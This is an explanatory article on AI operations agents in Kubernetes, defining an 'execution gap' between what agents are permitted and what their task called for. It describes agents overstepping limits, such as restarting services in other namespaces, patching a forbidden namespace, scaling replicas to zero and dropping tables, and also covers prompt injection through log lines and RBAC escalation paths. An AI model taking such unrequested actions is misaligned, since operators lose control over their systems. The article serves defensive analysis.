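# AI agents in Kubernetes: the gap between what they are permitted to do and what they do

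## How AI agents run in a Kubernetes cluster and act on it

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many machines. An engineer describes what should be running, and Kubernetes starts it and replaces the parts that fail. Operations teams have begun to give some of their Kubernetes work to AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists the agents' usual jobs as sorting alerts, reading logs and metrics, proposing and applying fixes, and writing scripts to diagnose faults.

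An agent needs permission for all this, and the permissions it gets seldom match its job exactly, so it can take an action that every rule in the cluster allows but nobody asked for. Understanding how this happens requires a rough picture of the cluster and of how the agent works.

### The parts of a cluster

According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a cluster consists of a control plane and a set of worker machines, called nodes. Applications run on the nodes in containers. A container holds a program and the files it needs. The program normally cannot see programs in other containers on the same node, although they all use the same operating-system kernel. Kubernetes manages containers in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit Kubernetes manages, made up of one or more containers that share storage and network resources.

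Pods are often replaced, so engineers rarely create them by hand. Instead, they write a Deployment, an object that specifies how many copies of a pod should exist and the template for making them. An example in the Kubernetes documentation specifies three copies. If one fails, Kubernetes makes another, and if the template changes, it replaces the old pods with new ones. Namespaces divide the objects in a cluster into named groups, so a company can keep its live payment services separate from its test copies and give people different permissions in each. The example below concerns a Deployment named "checkout" in a namespace named "prod-payments".

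The control plane keeps its record of all these objects in etcd, a key-value database. People, programs and the control plane's own components read and change that record through the API server, the part of the control plane that, in the Kubernetes documentation, exposes the HTTP interface. Other components act on what they find there: the scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, and the kubelet, a program on every node, keeps that node's pods running. To change a cluster is, nearly always, to send a request to the API server. (There are ways round it. Someone with the right cloud credentials can delete the machine under a node, and no rule in the API server will stop them.)

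### The agent loop

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next, and decides when the task is done. The model only takes in text and produces more text. The code around it assembles the input, called the context, from standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a function outside the model, made up of a tool name and arguments. The surrounding code carries out the call or passes it to a separate service called a tool server, then adds the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again.

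A tool's result has to go back into the context because the model keeps nothing else from one call to the next. Anything a tool returns can therefore affect what the agent does, which Podala Narasimha treats as the first security-relevant property of agents. A log line, which may come from any program in the cluster, reaches the model as text, just as the engineer's task does, and nothing in the loop forces the model to treat the log line as information and the task as an instruction. The same paper names two further properties. The choice of tool and arguments stays open until run time, and many agents carry notes from one session to the next, so a line of text can influence work that starts days later.

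Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic that agents use to discover and call a server's tools. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) notes that the protocol has since passed to the Agentic AI Foundation. The model reads an MCP server's tool descriptions as text, so they too become part of its context.

### Workload and operator

An AI agent is a workload in a Kubernetes cluster if its code runs in a pod there, and an operator if it changes the cluster. An agent can be one without being the other. A coding agent may run in a pod and edit a Git repository without ever sending the API server a request, while an agent outside the cluster can restart services inside it if it has credentials. The operations agents that Podala Narasimha analyses are both workloads and operators, and this combination matters because of how Kubernetes assigns identities.

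Every pod runs under a ServiceAccount, the identity its programs use to make requests to the API server. If the engineer names no account, the pod uses its namespace's default account, which can do little more than discover what the API offers, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. Role-based access control (RBAC) rules determine which verbs each identity may use, on which kinds of object, and where. Unless someone turns this off, Kubernetes also places a token for the account in the pod as a file. The token is short-lived, and Kubernetes rotates it. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* adds that the token stops working once the pod is gone.

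Any program running in a pod can read a file there if it has permission. When an agent writes a Python script to analyse logs and runs it immediately, the script has whatever access its environment provides, as Ibryam (2026) points out in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents*. If that environment is the agent's own pod, the script can use the agent's ServiceAccount, including any permissions that account has to change the cluster.

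Ibryam's essay recommends a particular product, the Agent Substrate runtime, but its account of how agents differ from earlier workloads does not depend on that product. A conventional service commonly uses one identity for everything it does. In Ibryam's example, two users ask the same agent to push a change to a repository, but one has write access and the other can only read. The agent uses the same ServiceAccount for both requests, and that account does not identify the user. Ibryam also estimates, without citing a measurement, that an interactive agent is idle for up to 95% of a session. Anyone who pays for memory will therefore want several sessions to take turns in one pod, which makes the problem worse because they all share the pod's identity.

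### What agents do in clusters in 2026

kagent, an open-source runtime that began at the company Solo.io in 2025, lets teams define agents as Kubernetes objects, and its makers list diagnosing broken connections between services, tracing slow applications, generating alerts and managing gradual rollouts among its uses. It is young software: version 1.0 is still an alpha release. CNCF's *kagent* records 913 contributing organisations, which shows interest and is no guide to how many production clusters let an agent make changes.

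The Agent Sandbox project, run by Kubernetes' special interest group for applications, addresses the script problem. Its *Overview* describes a Kubernetes object for a single long-lived, isolated pod, whose uses include running untrusted code written by a model.

Research systems show how broad an agent's role as operator can be. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a set of agents that take requests in plain language and cover the whole range of Kubernetes API operations. Reading is one of seven categories, and the others include deleting every pod in a namespace, running commands inside containers, draining nodes and approving certificates. When no existing tool fits a request, the system writes a new one, tests it in a sandbox and adds it to the set. The system has a test environment on Azure's managed Kubernetes service. In their own evaluation, the two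 researchers report 100% reliability over 200 queries and a 93% success rate in writing new tools, but neither figure counts actions that went beyond the request.

### One request, from alert to stored change

Podala Narasimha follows a single task through a proposed architecture. The paper contains a design and illustrative policies but no measurements. However, the task passes through standard Kubernetes mechanisms, and most of its route would be the same in a simpler setup.

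A monitoring system detects that "checkout" in "prod-payments" is returning too many errors and raises an alert. The alert carries a service's identity because no person has asked for anything yet. The text of the alert becomes the agent's task, and the agent's code sends the context to the model. To call the model, the agent needs a cloud credential. In Podala Narasimha's design, it obtains this credential through its ServiceAccount, and the credential permits only calls to the model.

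The model first calls a tool to read recent logs and metrics. In this design, one agent reads and another plans, though many agents do both. The tool call goes to an agent gateway, a proxy that authenticates, checks and records such calls. Here the agent authenticates with its own workload identity. The gateway allows a read in "prod-payments" and passes the call to a tool server. The logs come back and enter the model's context.

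The model chooses a second tool, `k8s_rollout_restart`, based on what is now in its context, and passes "checkout" and "prod-payments" as arguments. The gateway's policy requires human approval for disruptive actions in production, so the gateway holds the call until the on-call engineer approves it, then forwards it with an exchanged token. Token exchange trades a user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. This task began with an alert, however, so there was no user, and the walkthrough does not specify whether the token represents the alerting service or the engineer who approved the call.

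The tool server translates the call into a request to the API server. Kubernetes has no separate restart operation for a Deployment, so the tool server uses the usual method, a patch that writes the current time into the Deployment's pod template. This change makes Kubernetes replace the pods. The tool server attaches its own ServiceAccount token to the request, so the cluster checks the tool server's permissions. Every agent that may use this tool server therefore acts through the same account, unless the server passes along another user's identity with Kubernetes' impersonation headers. RBAC then applies that user's permissions, and the audit log records both names. In a simpler installation with no tool server, the agent sends the patch itself, with the token from its own pod.

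According to the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, the API server puts the request through a series of checks in a fixed order. Once the TLS-encrypted connection is established, the server authenticates the request. For a ServiceAccount token, it checks that the signature is correct, that the token is already valid and has not expired, that the objects it refers to still exist, and that its issuer intended it for this recipient. If authentication fails, the server returns status code 401; otherwise it gives the request a username made up of a fixed prefix, the namespace and the account name.

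The API server then authorizes the request, normally with RBAC, by checking whether this account may patch Deployments in "prod-payments". A cluster can run several authorization modules, and approval from any one of them is enough. If none approves the request, the API server returns a 403. RBAC does not check the contents of the patch, so permission to restart "checkout" by this method is also permission to change its container image or set its number of replicas to zero.

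The third stage, admission, checks the request's contents, and its modules can alter or reject the request. For instance, an admission policy might let an agent scale a Deployment but never to zero. Any one module can reject the request, whereas in authorization one module's approval is enough to let it through. Admission applies only to requests that create, modify, delete or connect to something. If the tool server fetched those logs from the API server, that earlier request passed authentication and RBAC without being checked by any admission policy.

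After admission, the API server checks that the object is well formed and writes it to etcd over its own connection. The requester's credential is not used for the rest of the change. No pod has restarted yet. The Deployment's controller, a program that runs continuously in the control plane, detects the changed template and requests new pods. The scheduler then assigns the pods to nodes, and the kubelets start them. All these steps run under the control plane's identities. Meanwhile, the tool server reports success, the report is added to the agent's context, and the model chooses whether to check the error rate, try something else or stop.

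By this point, the API server has checked the requester's identity, the verb, the namespace and the contents of the object. It never received the alert, and it cannot determine whether restarting "checkout" was a sensible response or whether anyone had asked for more than a diagnosis.

### Agents and controllers

Automated changes to a cluster are not new. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat because it monitors the current state and acts to bring it closer to the desired state. For example, when the Job controller detects a new Job, an object that describes a task with an end, it requests pods from the API server to run the task. It uses labels to distinguish its own pods from those that belong to Deployments, which it leaves alone.

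Controllers and agents both run in a loop and act through the same API server with the same kinds of credential. A controller's code determines its next request, so an engineer can read the code in advance, list the requests it can make and write an RBAC role to match. An agent's behaviour, as Podala Narasimha puts it, is a function of the model, the prompt and everything that enters the context during the task, and what enters during the task does not exist when someone writes the role. A controller's loop also never finishes and never takes up a new line of work, whereas an agent decides whether to continue or finish, which CNCF counts among its defining attributes.

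The contrast between controllers and agents is less sharp in practice. Controllers have bugs, and some have far more permissions than they use. Agents also contain much ordinary code. For example, KubeIntellect routes its tasks through a finite-state machine, and a tool server that offers only a restart cannot delete a namespace, whatever the model outputs. Code can limit the actions available to an agent, but the model's output determines which of them the agent takes.

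A controller that restarts the checkout service's Deployment when errors pass a threshold would need permission to send one kind of patch to one object. An agent that receives the same alert might restart the service, add replicas, roll back to last week's image, or conclude that the fault lies in a database in another namespace. Whoever writes the agent's RBAC role has to decide beforehand which of these to allow. If the agent is to be useful for other alerts too, the role will allow several actions that this alert did not call for.

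## What an agentic execution gap is

An agentic execution gap is the set of actions an agent takes outside its task. For example, the agent that receives the checkout alert might restart a service in another namespace. Its role allows the restart, but nobody asked for it.

"Agentic execution gap" is not an established term. Searches of the web, preprints and news in October 2026 found no security text that uses it, so any definition of it is a stipulation. Writers use several similar-sounding phrases for quite different things.

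### Phrases that sound alike

The phrase closest to "agentic execution gap" comes from marketing. Malik's *The Agentic AI Execution Gap*, written for the software company Jitterbit, describes banks and insurers that want agents but have not yet connected the systems those agents would need. AWS's *Agentic AI* describes a similar shortfall between ambition and delivery, based on a survey of 623 business decision-makers. In both cases, a company closes the gap by getting its agents to do more.

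In security, the nearest phrase is "authorization–execution gap", which already has two meanings. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (10 May 2026) define it as the divergence between what a principal (whoever delegates the task) intends to authorize and what the agent ultimately executes. Nutalapati's blog post *Authorization Is Not Enforcement*, which search engines had indexed by 3 May, uses the same words for a different fault. In the post, a system approves an email to one address, but something alters the request and the tool sends the email to another address. The post's remedy is a signed hash of the approved request, which a proxy recomputes just before execution. This would catch the altered email, but not an agent that requests the wrong restart, gets automatic approval and carries it out exactly as approved. Nutalapati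 calls that problem "intent integrity" and leaves it unsolved.

Other uses are less closely related. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* uses "intent-execution gap" for the difference between what a model intends and what the code around it executes, which is mainly a performance problem. Okta uses "authorization gap" for cases where a system checks an agent's permissions when it retrieves data but doesn't check who then sees the output. *Faramesh* (2026) uses "autonomy gap" to mean that agents can reach the point of execution faster than policies or reviewers can judge whether they should. The only page of this kind about clusters, NHI Management Group's *Why do AI agents complicate Kubernetes RBAC models?*, warns of a gap between declared permissions and actual behaviour but defines neither.

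The closest precedent comes from automated cryptocurrency trading. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) compares the set of actions an operator intends to authorize with the larger set the deployed system can execute. It defines a "Delegation Gap" as the expected loss from executable actions outside the intended set. Sets are also the right tool for describing the gap in Kubernetes clusters, but more than two are needed.

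### Four sets of actions

An action here is one operation, with its arguments, on one object. Four sets of actions matter for any run of an agent:

- $W$, the written policy: what the organisation's rules and configuration say the agent may do. Where a rule and a configuration file disagree, the stricter one counts.
- $P$, the effective permission: everything the running system would let the agent do, whatever $W$ says.
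- $T$, the task scope: what the person or process assigning the task meant the agent to do.
- $E$, the executed actions: what the agent did.

$P$ includes more than the agent's own role permits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an almost identical quantity, "effective authority", as the operations on resources that an agent can cause a deployment to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. If a tool server will delete pods on request, deleting pods is in $P$ for every agent that can call it.

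$E$ always lies within $P$, because an action that happened is an action the system let happen. This holds even if the agent exploited a bug, in which case $P$ was larger than anyone knew. A request that the API server refuses never enters $E$. The gap is then

$$E \setminus T,$$

the executed actions outside the task scope, and it splits into two parts:

$$E \setminus T = \big((E \setminus T) \cap W\big) \;\cup\; \big((E \setminus T) \setminus W\big).$$

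The first part consists of out-of-scope actions that the written policy allowed, so the policy was too broad for the task. The second consists of those the written policy forbade but the system let through, so nothing enforced the policy. NHI Management Group's *What breaks when policy says one thing and the agent executes another?* describes a control in that second condition as "declarative rather than operational". Fixing the first problem requires rewriting the policy, while fixing the second requires enforcing a policy that may already be fine.

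Excess permission is $P \setminus T$, everything the agent could do that its task did not call for. The gap always lies inside it, but excess permission is only the opportunity. A case in Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, separates the two. Developers ran coding agents with approvals turned off and production database credentials within reach, and during debugging two of the agents issued DROP TABLE commands against production systems. A review found that both tables were temporary ones that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild, and that the commands matched the intended work. The gap was therefore empty. The excess permission was large, since no control distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. (The three work for a security company, Bluebear, and have not released the records behind the case.)

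### Sixty combinations

In an invented example, an agent's role allows three verbs (get, list and patch) on two kinds of object (Deployments and pods) in ten namespaces, which makes 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 combinations. An engineer asks the agent to restart "checkout" in "prod-payments" and confirm that new pods are running. The task needs three combinations in that namespace (get Deployments, patch Deployments and list pods), so the other 57 are excess.

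The company also has a written rule that agents must not change anything in "prod-ledger", one of the ten namespaces, but nobody updated the role to match. The rule excludes patching Deployments and patching pods in that namespace, so $W$ covers 58 combinations, while $P$ still covers all 60.

The agent reads the Deployment, restarts it and lists the pods. The new pods also fail, with an error message that mentions the cart service, so the agent restarts "cart" in "prod-cart". That does not help, so the agent raises a connection limit on a Deployment in "prod-ledger".

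| Request | In task scope | Written policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get "checkout" Deployment | Yes | Allows | Part of the task |
| Patch "checkout" to restart it | Yes | Allows | Part of the task |
| List pods in "prod-payments" | Yes | Allows | Part of the task |
| Patch "cart" to restart it | No | Allows | Gap: policy too broad |
| Patch a Deployment in "prod-ledger" | No | Forbids | Gap: policy not enforced |

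Two of the five logged actions fall in the gap. Borjigin and colleagues would report an out-of-scope rate of 40%, the share of logged actions outside the intended set. They also report a loss-weighted share, which is the share of the loss that out-of-scope actions caused. If the ledger change interrupted payments and the other four requests did no damage, that share is practically 100%. A team would want both figures because they measure different things.

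Suppose the team cuts the role to the three combinations. The API server now refuses the cart and ledger patches, and the count of excess combinations falls from 57 to zero. On the next run, the agent restarts "checkout", sees the new pods fail, and stops the errors by setting the number of replicas to zero. RBAC does not check a patch's contents, so this request falls under the same combination as the restart. The company has no written rule about replicas, so the shutdown falls in the first part of the gap, even though the role has no excess combinations.

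The unit of counting is the problem, because a combination covers several actions and the task needed only one of them. Weights help a little. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for a read, 3 for a write and 9 for administration, which would give the original 57 combinations (38 reads and 19 patches) a score of 95. But whatever its weight, the one patch the smaller role still allows covers both a restart and a shutdown. Counts of combinations are useful for comparing two roles, but a count of zero does not mean that the excess permission is gone.

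### Hard cases

If the engineer had typed only "sort out checkout", the task scope would be hard to determine. The agent can't see what the engineer meant, only the instructions, which Wu and colleagues call an incomplete proxy for the intention because exceptions and stopping rules often go unstated. People who hire others have the same problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law of agency to AI, points out that an agent told to sell a product, but not on which platforms or to which customers, has to use discretion. Someone who gives such an instruction intends the agent to fill in the ordinary details, so $T$ includes the ordinary means of doing the job.

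When an action goes beyond the ordinary means of doing a task, sometimes nobody knows whether the task covers it. Salomon and colleagues check whether the evidence about a task (instructions, tickets, organisational policy, approved exceptions) supports an action, contradicts it or leaves its status unknown. An unknown action is reviewed but does not automatically count as a violation. The same approach works for the gap, but makes its size a range. Under "sort out checkout", the ledger change is out of scope, since a written rule is good evidence that the engineer did not mean to include it. The status of the "cart" restart is unknown, so the gap contains one or two actions.

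The agent's actions also have to be compared with what the engineer meant at the time, because an engineer who sees a good outcome will be inclined to say that the restart of "cart" was included. The engineer can extend the task scope by approving an action beforehand, but not by being relieved at the result.

Borjigin and colleagues replace intention with a written specification of permitted tools, risk limits, and market and account conditions, so that a program can label every action. The labels are reproducible, but where the specification is loose, an action nobody wanted counts as in scope. Stating the scope in the prompt has a different drawback, because it changes what the agent does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, and the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0%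 to 17.1%. Those runs were coding tasks in test environments and did not involve a cluster.

A permitted action may also be merely unwise. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to restart "checkout", and it does so at the busiest minute of the day. The agent has shown poor judgement, but there is no gap because it did what the engineer asked. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) groups such cases with others under "behavioral governance failure", in which an agent stays within its authorization but violates its owner's expectations. That category is too broad here. One of its examples, choosing an irreversible change when a reversible one would do, may be only bad judgement. Another, publishing material without a mandatory editorial review, belongs in the gap because the owner never meant to allow it.

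Definitions also differ on whether mistakes count. Under the set definition, an agent that restarts "checkout" in the wrong namespace because it misread a name has acted outside $T$, so the action counts toward the gap. Wu and colleagues exclude pure capability failures, such as choosing the wrong tool, from their gap. The set definition does not depend on why the agent acted, which makes it easier to apply to a log but less informative about causes.

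An agent may also take a harmless shortcut, such as reading a Deployment in a test namespace, which its task did not call for, to see what a working configuration looks like. Qu and colleagues would not count this, because their definition of an overeager action requires either a change of state or a read from a list of sensitive places. It counts here because whether a read was harmless depends on what the object contained, which may become clear only later, and the permission that allowed it is the same either way. A read can also be the whole problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study with 18 scripted actions, 7 of them out of scope, includes an agent that reads bank activity to help budget for a trip. Counting everything produces a long list of trivial entries for an agent that reads widely, so anyone who reports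 a gap should separate reads from writes and state the harm alongside.

A run can also go out of scope although each step looks fine, and a checker that looks at each request alone will miss this. Wu and colleagues imagine a customer, Alice, who wants an economy flight for under $250. One agent picks the time, another picks a $235 ticket, and a booking service adds $28 in fees without checking her budget, which brings the total to $263. In a cluster, an agent that may remove one replica at a time could do so until none is left. The definition handles such cases if $T$ can contain limits on a whole run. The first action in the gap is then the one that crosses the limit, which in Alice's case is the $28 charge.

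### Escalation, excessive agency and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation means obtaining permissions that one's role does not grant. Podala Narasimha lists the direct paths to it in a cluster, including reading secrets, running commands in pods, requesting ServiceAccount tokens and editing RBAC objects. The restart of "cart" used none of these. An agent can also escalate its privileges without an execution gap, if a security team asks it to test whether escalation is possible.

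The term "excessive agency" comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. According to Salomon and colleagues, OWASP gives its root causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. These are conditions of a deployment before the agent does anything, whereas an execution gap is something that happened in a particular run. A deployment with far too much agency may go for months without one. Not all writers keep to this distinction. Podala Narasimha puts excessive agency in the same class as tool misuse and illustrates both with an event, an agent setting replicas to zero in production.

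A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Only one of Ibryam's two users may write to a repository. If the other asks the agent to push a change and it does, the push is what the person assigning the task meant. It is therefore in $T$ and the gap is empty, even though the organisation's policy forbids that user to write. Checking an agent only against its task would miss this case. In prompt injection, the attacker who plants an instruction in a log line did not assign the task and cannot add to its scope. An agent that follows the planted instruction is also a confused deputy, but its action is in the gap.

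### Is this only least privilege?

A security engineer could fairly object that all this restates an old principle in new notation. *SkillScope* (2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that every program should operate with the fewest privileges its job requires. Excess permission is the amount by which a deployment falls short of that. Perfect least privilege for each task would put $P$ within $T$. Since $E$ lies within $P$, $E \setminus T$ would then be empty, and there would be no gap.

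$P \subseteq T$ is hard to achieve because the task scope changes with every task. *SkillScope* gives an example in which sending a report to an outside address is legitimate for one request and excessive for another. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose GitHub token gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools, but a token limited to those wouldn't let the assistant do its next task, fixing a failing build. In a cluster, even the narrowest role that verbs, kinds and namespaces could define, the one with three combinations, still permitted the shutdown.

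*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It argues that enterprises settled for role-based permissions because they could not reissue a person's permissions for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text from which software can compute a permission set immediately. That would make $P$ much smaller. But the software relies on the task's wording, and a request like "sort out checkout" is as ambiguous for the software as it is for the agent.

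Wu and colleagues face the same complaint, that theirs is only a new label for known failures. They reply that tracing a failure to its source leads to better defences and fairer blame. This is plausible, but their position paper does not test it. A more modest reason for a separate term is that excess permission and the gap require different evidence. An auditor can find excess permission by examining roles, credentials and tool servers before the agent runs, but finding the gap requires a record of a run and some account of what the person who assigned the task meant.

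## How agents come to hold more permission than their task needs

An agent can act outside its task only in ways that some credential allows. In a cluster, role-based access control (RBAC) determines what most credentials allow, and it makes it much easier to give permission than to see how much permission an agent has.

### How RBAC decides a request

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four kinds of object used to grant permissions. A Role lists permissions within one namespace, and a ClusterRole lists permissions that can apply across the cluster. Each permission pairs verbs, such as get, list, patch or delete, with kinds of object, which Kubernetes calls resources. A role has no effect until a binding attaches it to a user, a group or a ServiceAccount. A RoleBinding grants the role's permissions in one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in every namespace, including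 any created later.

Suppose a ServiceAccount asks to patch the "checkout" Deployment in "prod-payments". The API server finds the bindings that cover this namespace and name the account or a group it belongs to. It then looks through the attached roles for a rule that allows patching Deployments, and one match is enough. If $R(b)$ is the set of requests that a binding $b$ allows, an account $s$ with the bindings $B(s)$ may make any request in

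$$A(s) = \bigcup_{b \in B(s)} R(b).$$

A new binding can add permissions to this set but never remove them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, RBAC has no deny rules, so nobody can define a role as "everything except the ledger".

This is one way a rule like the ban on changes in "prod-ledger" ends up written down but not enforced. Enforcing it through RBAC takes far more work than creating a single ClusterRoleBinding. The company would have to bind a role that allows patching separately in each of the other nine namespaces. It would also have to make sure that no other binding covers "prod-ledger", such as one for a group that contains every ServiceAccount.

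A rule can restrict some verbs to objects with particular names, but it can't restrict which changes those verbs make to them. Even a role limited to "checkout" would therefore permit both the restart and the shutdown.

Roles can also use a wildcard in place of a list of verbs or resources. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against this because a wildcard also covers kinds of object that do not exist yet. Teams often extend Kubernetes with new kinds, such as those for databases or certificates, and an agent with a wildcard role gains permissions on each one as soon as it is installed. The same guidance warns against adding users to the system:masters group, whose members bypass RBAC, so deleting their bindings does not reduce their access.

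### Permissions with hidden reach

Some permissions let their holder obtain others, so a role that lists them understates what its holder can do. The effects below come from Kubernetes guidance, except for the effect of running commands in pods, which the guidance doesn't list separately. Podala Narasimha would withhold this permission from agents because it is a direct path to escalation.

| Permission | Effect |
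|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that manage pods | Access to the secrets, configuration and storage that pods in the namespace can mount, and to the API rights of every ServiceAccount there |
| List or watch secrets | Access to the contents of the secrets, as with get |
| Run commands in pods | Use of the files, credentials and network access available inside the pod |
| Create tokens for ServiceAccounts | The rights of those accounts |
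| Impersonate | The rights of other users |
| Get `nodes/proxy` | Command execution in every pod on the node, outside admission control and audit logging |
| Bind or escalate | The ability to hand out rights that the holder does not have |
| Patch namespaces | The ability to change labels on which pod-security and network rules may depend |

The first row matters most for operations agents. A pod can run under any ServiceAccount in its namespace, so an agent that may create pods in "prod-payments" effectively has the rights of every account there. If no pod-security rule prevents it, the agent can also run a privileged pod and gain access to the node. The Kubernetes project therefore advises cluster operators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

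The guidance covers creating workloads, but permission to patch a Deployment gives much the same access, because a patch can change the template for new pods, including the account they run under. An agent holding the role with three combinations can therefore use any account in its namespace, even though the role had no excess permission by count.

The permissions in the rows on secrets and nodes make it risky to give a read-only agent get and list on every resource, though that is the natural choice. Such a role exposes every password and key in the cluster's secrets, because a list response includes their contents. It also includes get on `nodes/proxy`, a route through the API server to the kubelet on each node, and the kubelet can run commands in that node's pods. The Kubernetes documentation warns that this permission is not read-only.

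The Kubernetes project suggests that administrators work from a low-privileged account that can impersonate a stronger one, to prevent accidental changes. The extra step gives a person a moment to reconsider, but an agent can impersonate the stronger account just by adding an argument to a tool call, so the same setup can be a risk when an agent uses it.

### Adding up an agent's reach

An agent's own ServiceAccount may grant only a small part of the agent's access. In Podala Narasimha's proposed architecture, the agent's pod has no network route to the API server, and every change to the cluster goes through tool servers that hold the necessary credentials. An auditor who looked only at the agent's role in that cluster would learn almost nothing about what the agent could do.

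If the agent's pod can reach the API server, its effective permission includes at least

$$A(s) \;\cup\; C \;\cup\; \bigcup_i \,(K_i \cap F_i).$$

$A(s)$ is what the agent's own account may do in the cluster, and $C$ is what its cloud identity may do outside the cluster. For each tool server $i$ that the agent can call, $K_i$ is what the server's credentials allow and $F_i$ is what its functions can do. If a server has a powerful account but offers only a restart function, it adds only restarts. If one of its functions runs arbitrary shell commands, however, $F_i$ hardly limits anything, and the agent gains nearly all of $K_i$. The expression is a lower bound because the permissions in the table above can lead to further credentials.

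An agent's cloud permissions are easy to overlook. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let a pod exchange its ServiceAccount's identity for short-lived cloud credentials, so it can call a hosted model or read a storage bucket without a stored key. The cloud provider's permission system determines what those credentials allow. If they let the agent delete virtual machines, an audit of every Role and ClusterRole will not show it.

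A tool server can give a read-only agent write access. Suppose a team deploys an agent to answer questions about the "prod-payments" namespace. Its role allows get, list and watch on Deployments and pods there, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 combinations of verb, resource and namespace, all of them reads. To look up related services elsewhere, the agent calls a tool server that another team installed for a repair agent. The server offers functions to get, list and patch, and its account may do all three to Deployments and pods in ten namespaces, including "prod-payments", which makes 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 combinations. Four of the agent's six combinations are among those 60, so its effective permission covers 6 + 60 − 4 = 62 combinations, 20 of which are patches.

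A patch made through the tool server carries that server's token, so the API server doesn't check the agent's role. It would help if the team left the patch function off the model's tool list. But that list is part of the agent's configuration, and a script in the agent's pod could still call the function unless the tool server checks who is calling.

In this example the tool server is a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. An agent can also be a confused deputy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government agencies from five countries, describes an agent with broad write access to company devices so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the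 IT group allowed to delete logs.

A cluster can have both deputies in a row. A developer with read access asks the agent for a change, the agent calls the tool server, and the tool server patches the Deployment under its own account. The API server's audit log then names only the tool server, not the developer or the agent. Passing the developer's identity along with the request would prevent this, but every component on the way has to support it. The problem can occur even when the developer asks in good faith for a change that they could not make themselves.

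### Why grants start broad

People usually have to write an agent's role before they know what task it will be given. HolmesGPT's *Kubernetes Permissions*, part of the documentation for a troubleshooting agent, recommends read access to all non-sensitive resources in the cluster so the agent can investigate problems in any namespace. This is reasonable, since an alert in one namespace may have its cause in another.

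Conventional deployment tools have the same problem, and some have much more than read access. According to Octopus Deploy's *Octopus Kubernetes agent permissions*, the pods that run a customer's deployment steps have administrator access to the whole cluster by default, so that they can deploy any object in any namespace. The Octopus agent is not an AI agent. It carries out deployment processes that the customer has configured, whereas an AI agent with the same access would choose its own steps.

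The person who writes the role also has an incentive to grant extra permissions, because a missing permission makes the agent fail in its first week and somebody complains, while an unnecessary one may cause no error for years. HolmesGPT's documentation suggests that a narrow role is less of a problem than it looks, at least for diagnosis. When the agent lacks a permission, it works with the resources it can reach and tells the user what it could not examine. Working with partial access is riskier for an agent that makes repairs, because an incomplete repair can be worse than none.

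### Why they stay broad

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The owner evaluates the permissions only when the agent is first deployed, and other agents come to rely on it over time. None of this is unusual, but when an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, the attacker inherits the agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs appear legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

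An agent can accumulate permissions as it moves from testing to production and connects to more systems. A team first tries it in a test cluster with a wide role, because mistakes there do little harm. The trial goes well, and someone copies the configuration to production, including the wide role. Later the team connects the agent to its ticket system, Git repositories and monitoring. Each connection may bring a tool server with its own credentials, which give the agent more access. The person who approves the fifth tool server has little reason to review the first four again, although the agent can now combine all five.

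Permission can also grow without anyone changing the agent. A wildcard role covers kinds of object added later, and a ClusterRoleBinding covers namespaces created later. An upgrade may add functions to a shared tool server, which enlarges $F_i$ for every agent that can call it.

Taking permission away is harder than granting it. Permissions from different bindings add up, so deleting one binding may not remove a permission. Narrowing a shared account's permissions may break another agent that uses the account, and engineers need a record of what each agent has done to find out which permissions are unused. Bindings can also outlast the accounts they name. Kubernetes guidance recommends reviewing them periodically because a new user with the same name as a deleted one can inherit the old rights. Similarly, if a team removes a pilot agent but leaves its bindings, a later ServiceAccount with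 the same name can inherit the agent's permissions.

### What common installations grant

kagent shows what a team gets if it accepts the defaults. In August 2026, the configuration reference for kagent's Helm chart, the package that installs it, listed ten agents that it switches on by default. Their jobs include managing software packages, network policies and gradual rollouts. The chart also installs a shared tool server. Unless the installer lists particular namespaces, it creates cluster-wide roles, and kagent's controller watches every namespace. The default authentication mode for the controller is "unsecure", and the optional login proxy is off. The default network settings do keep the controller's service inside the cluster, which limits who can reach it.

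By default, the containers cannot run as root, gain extra privileges or write to their root file system. These settings help protect the node from a misbehaving program, but they do not limit what the program may do through the API server.

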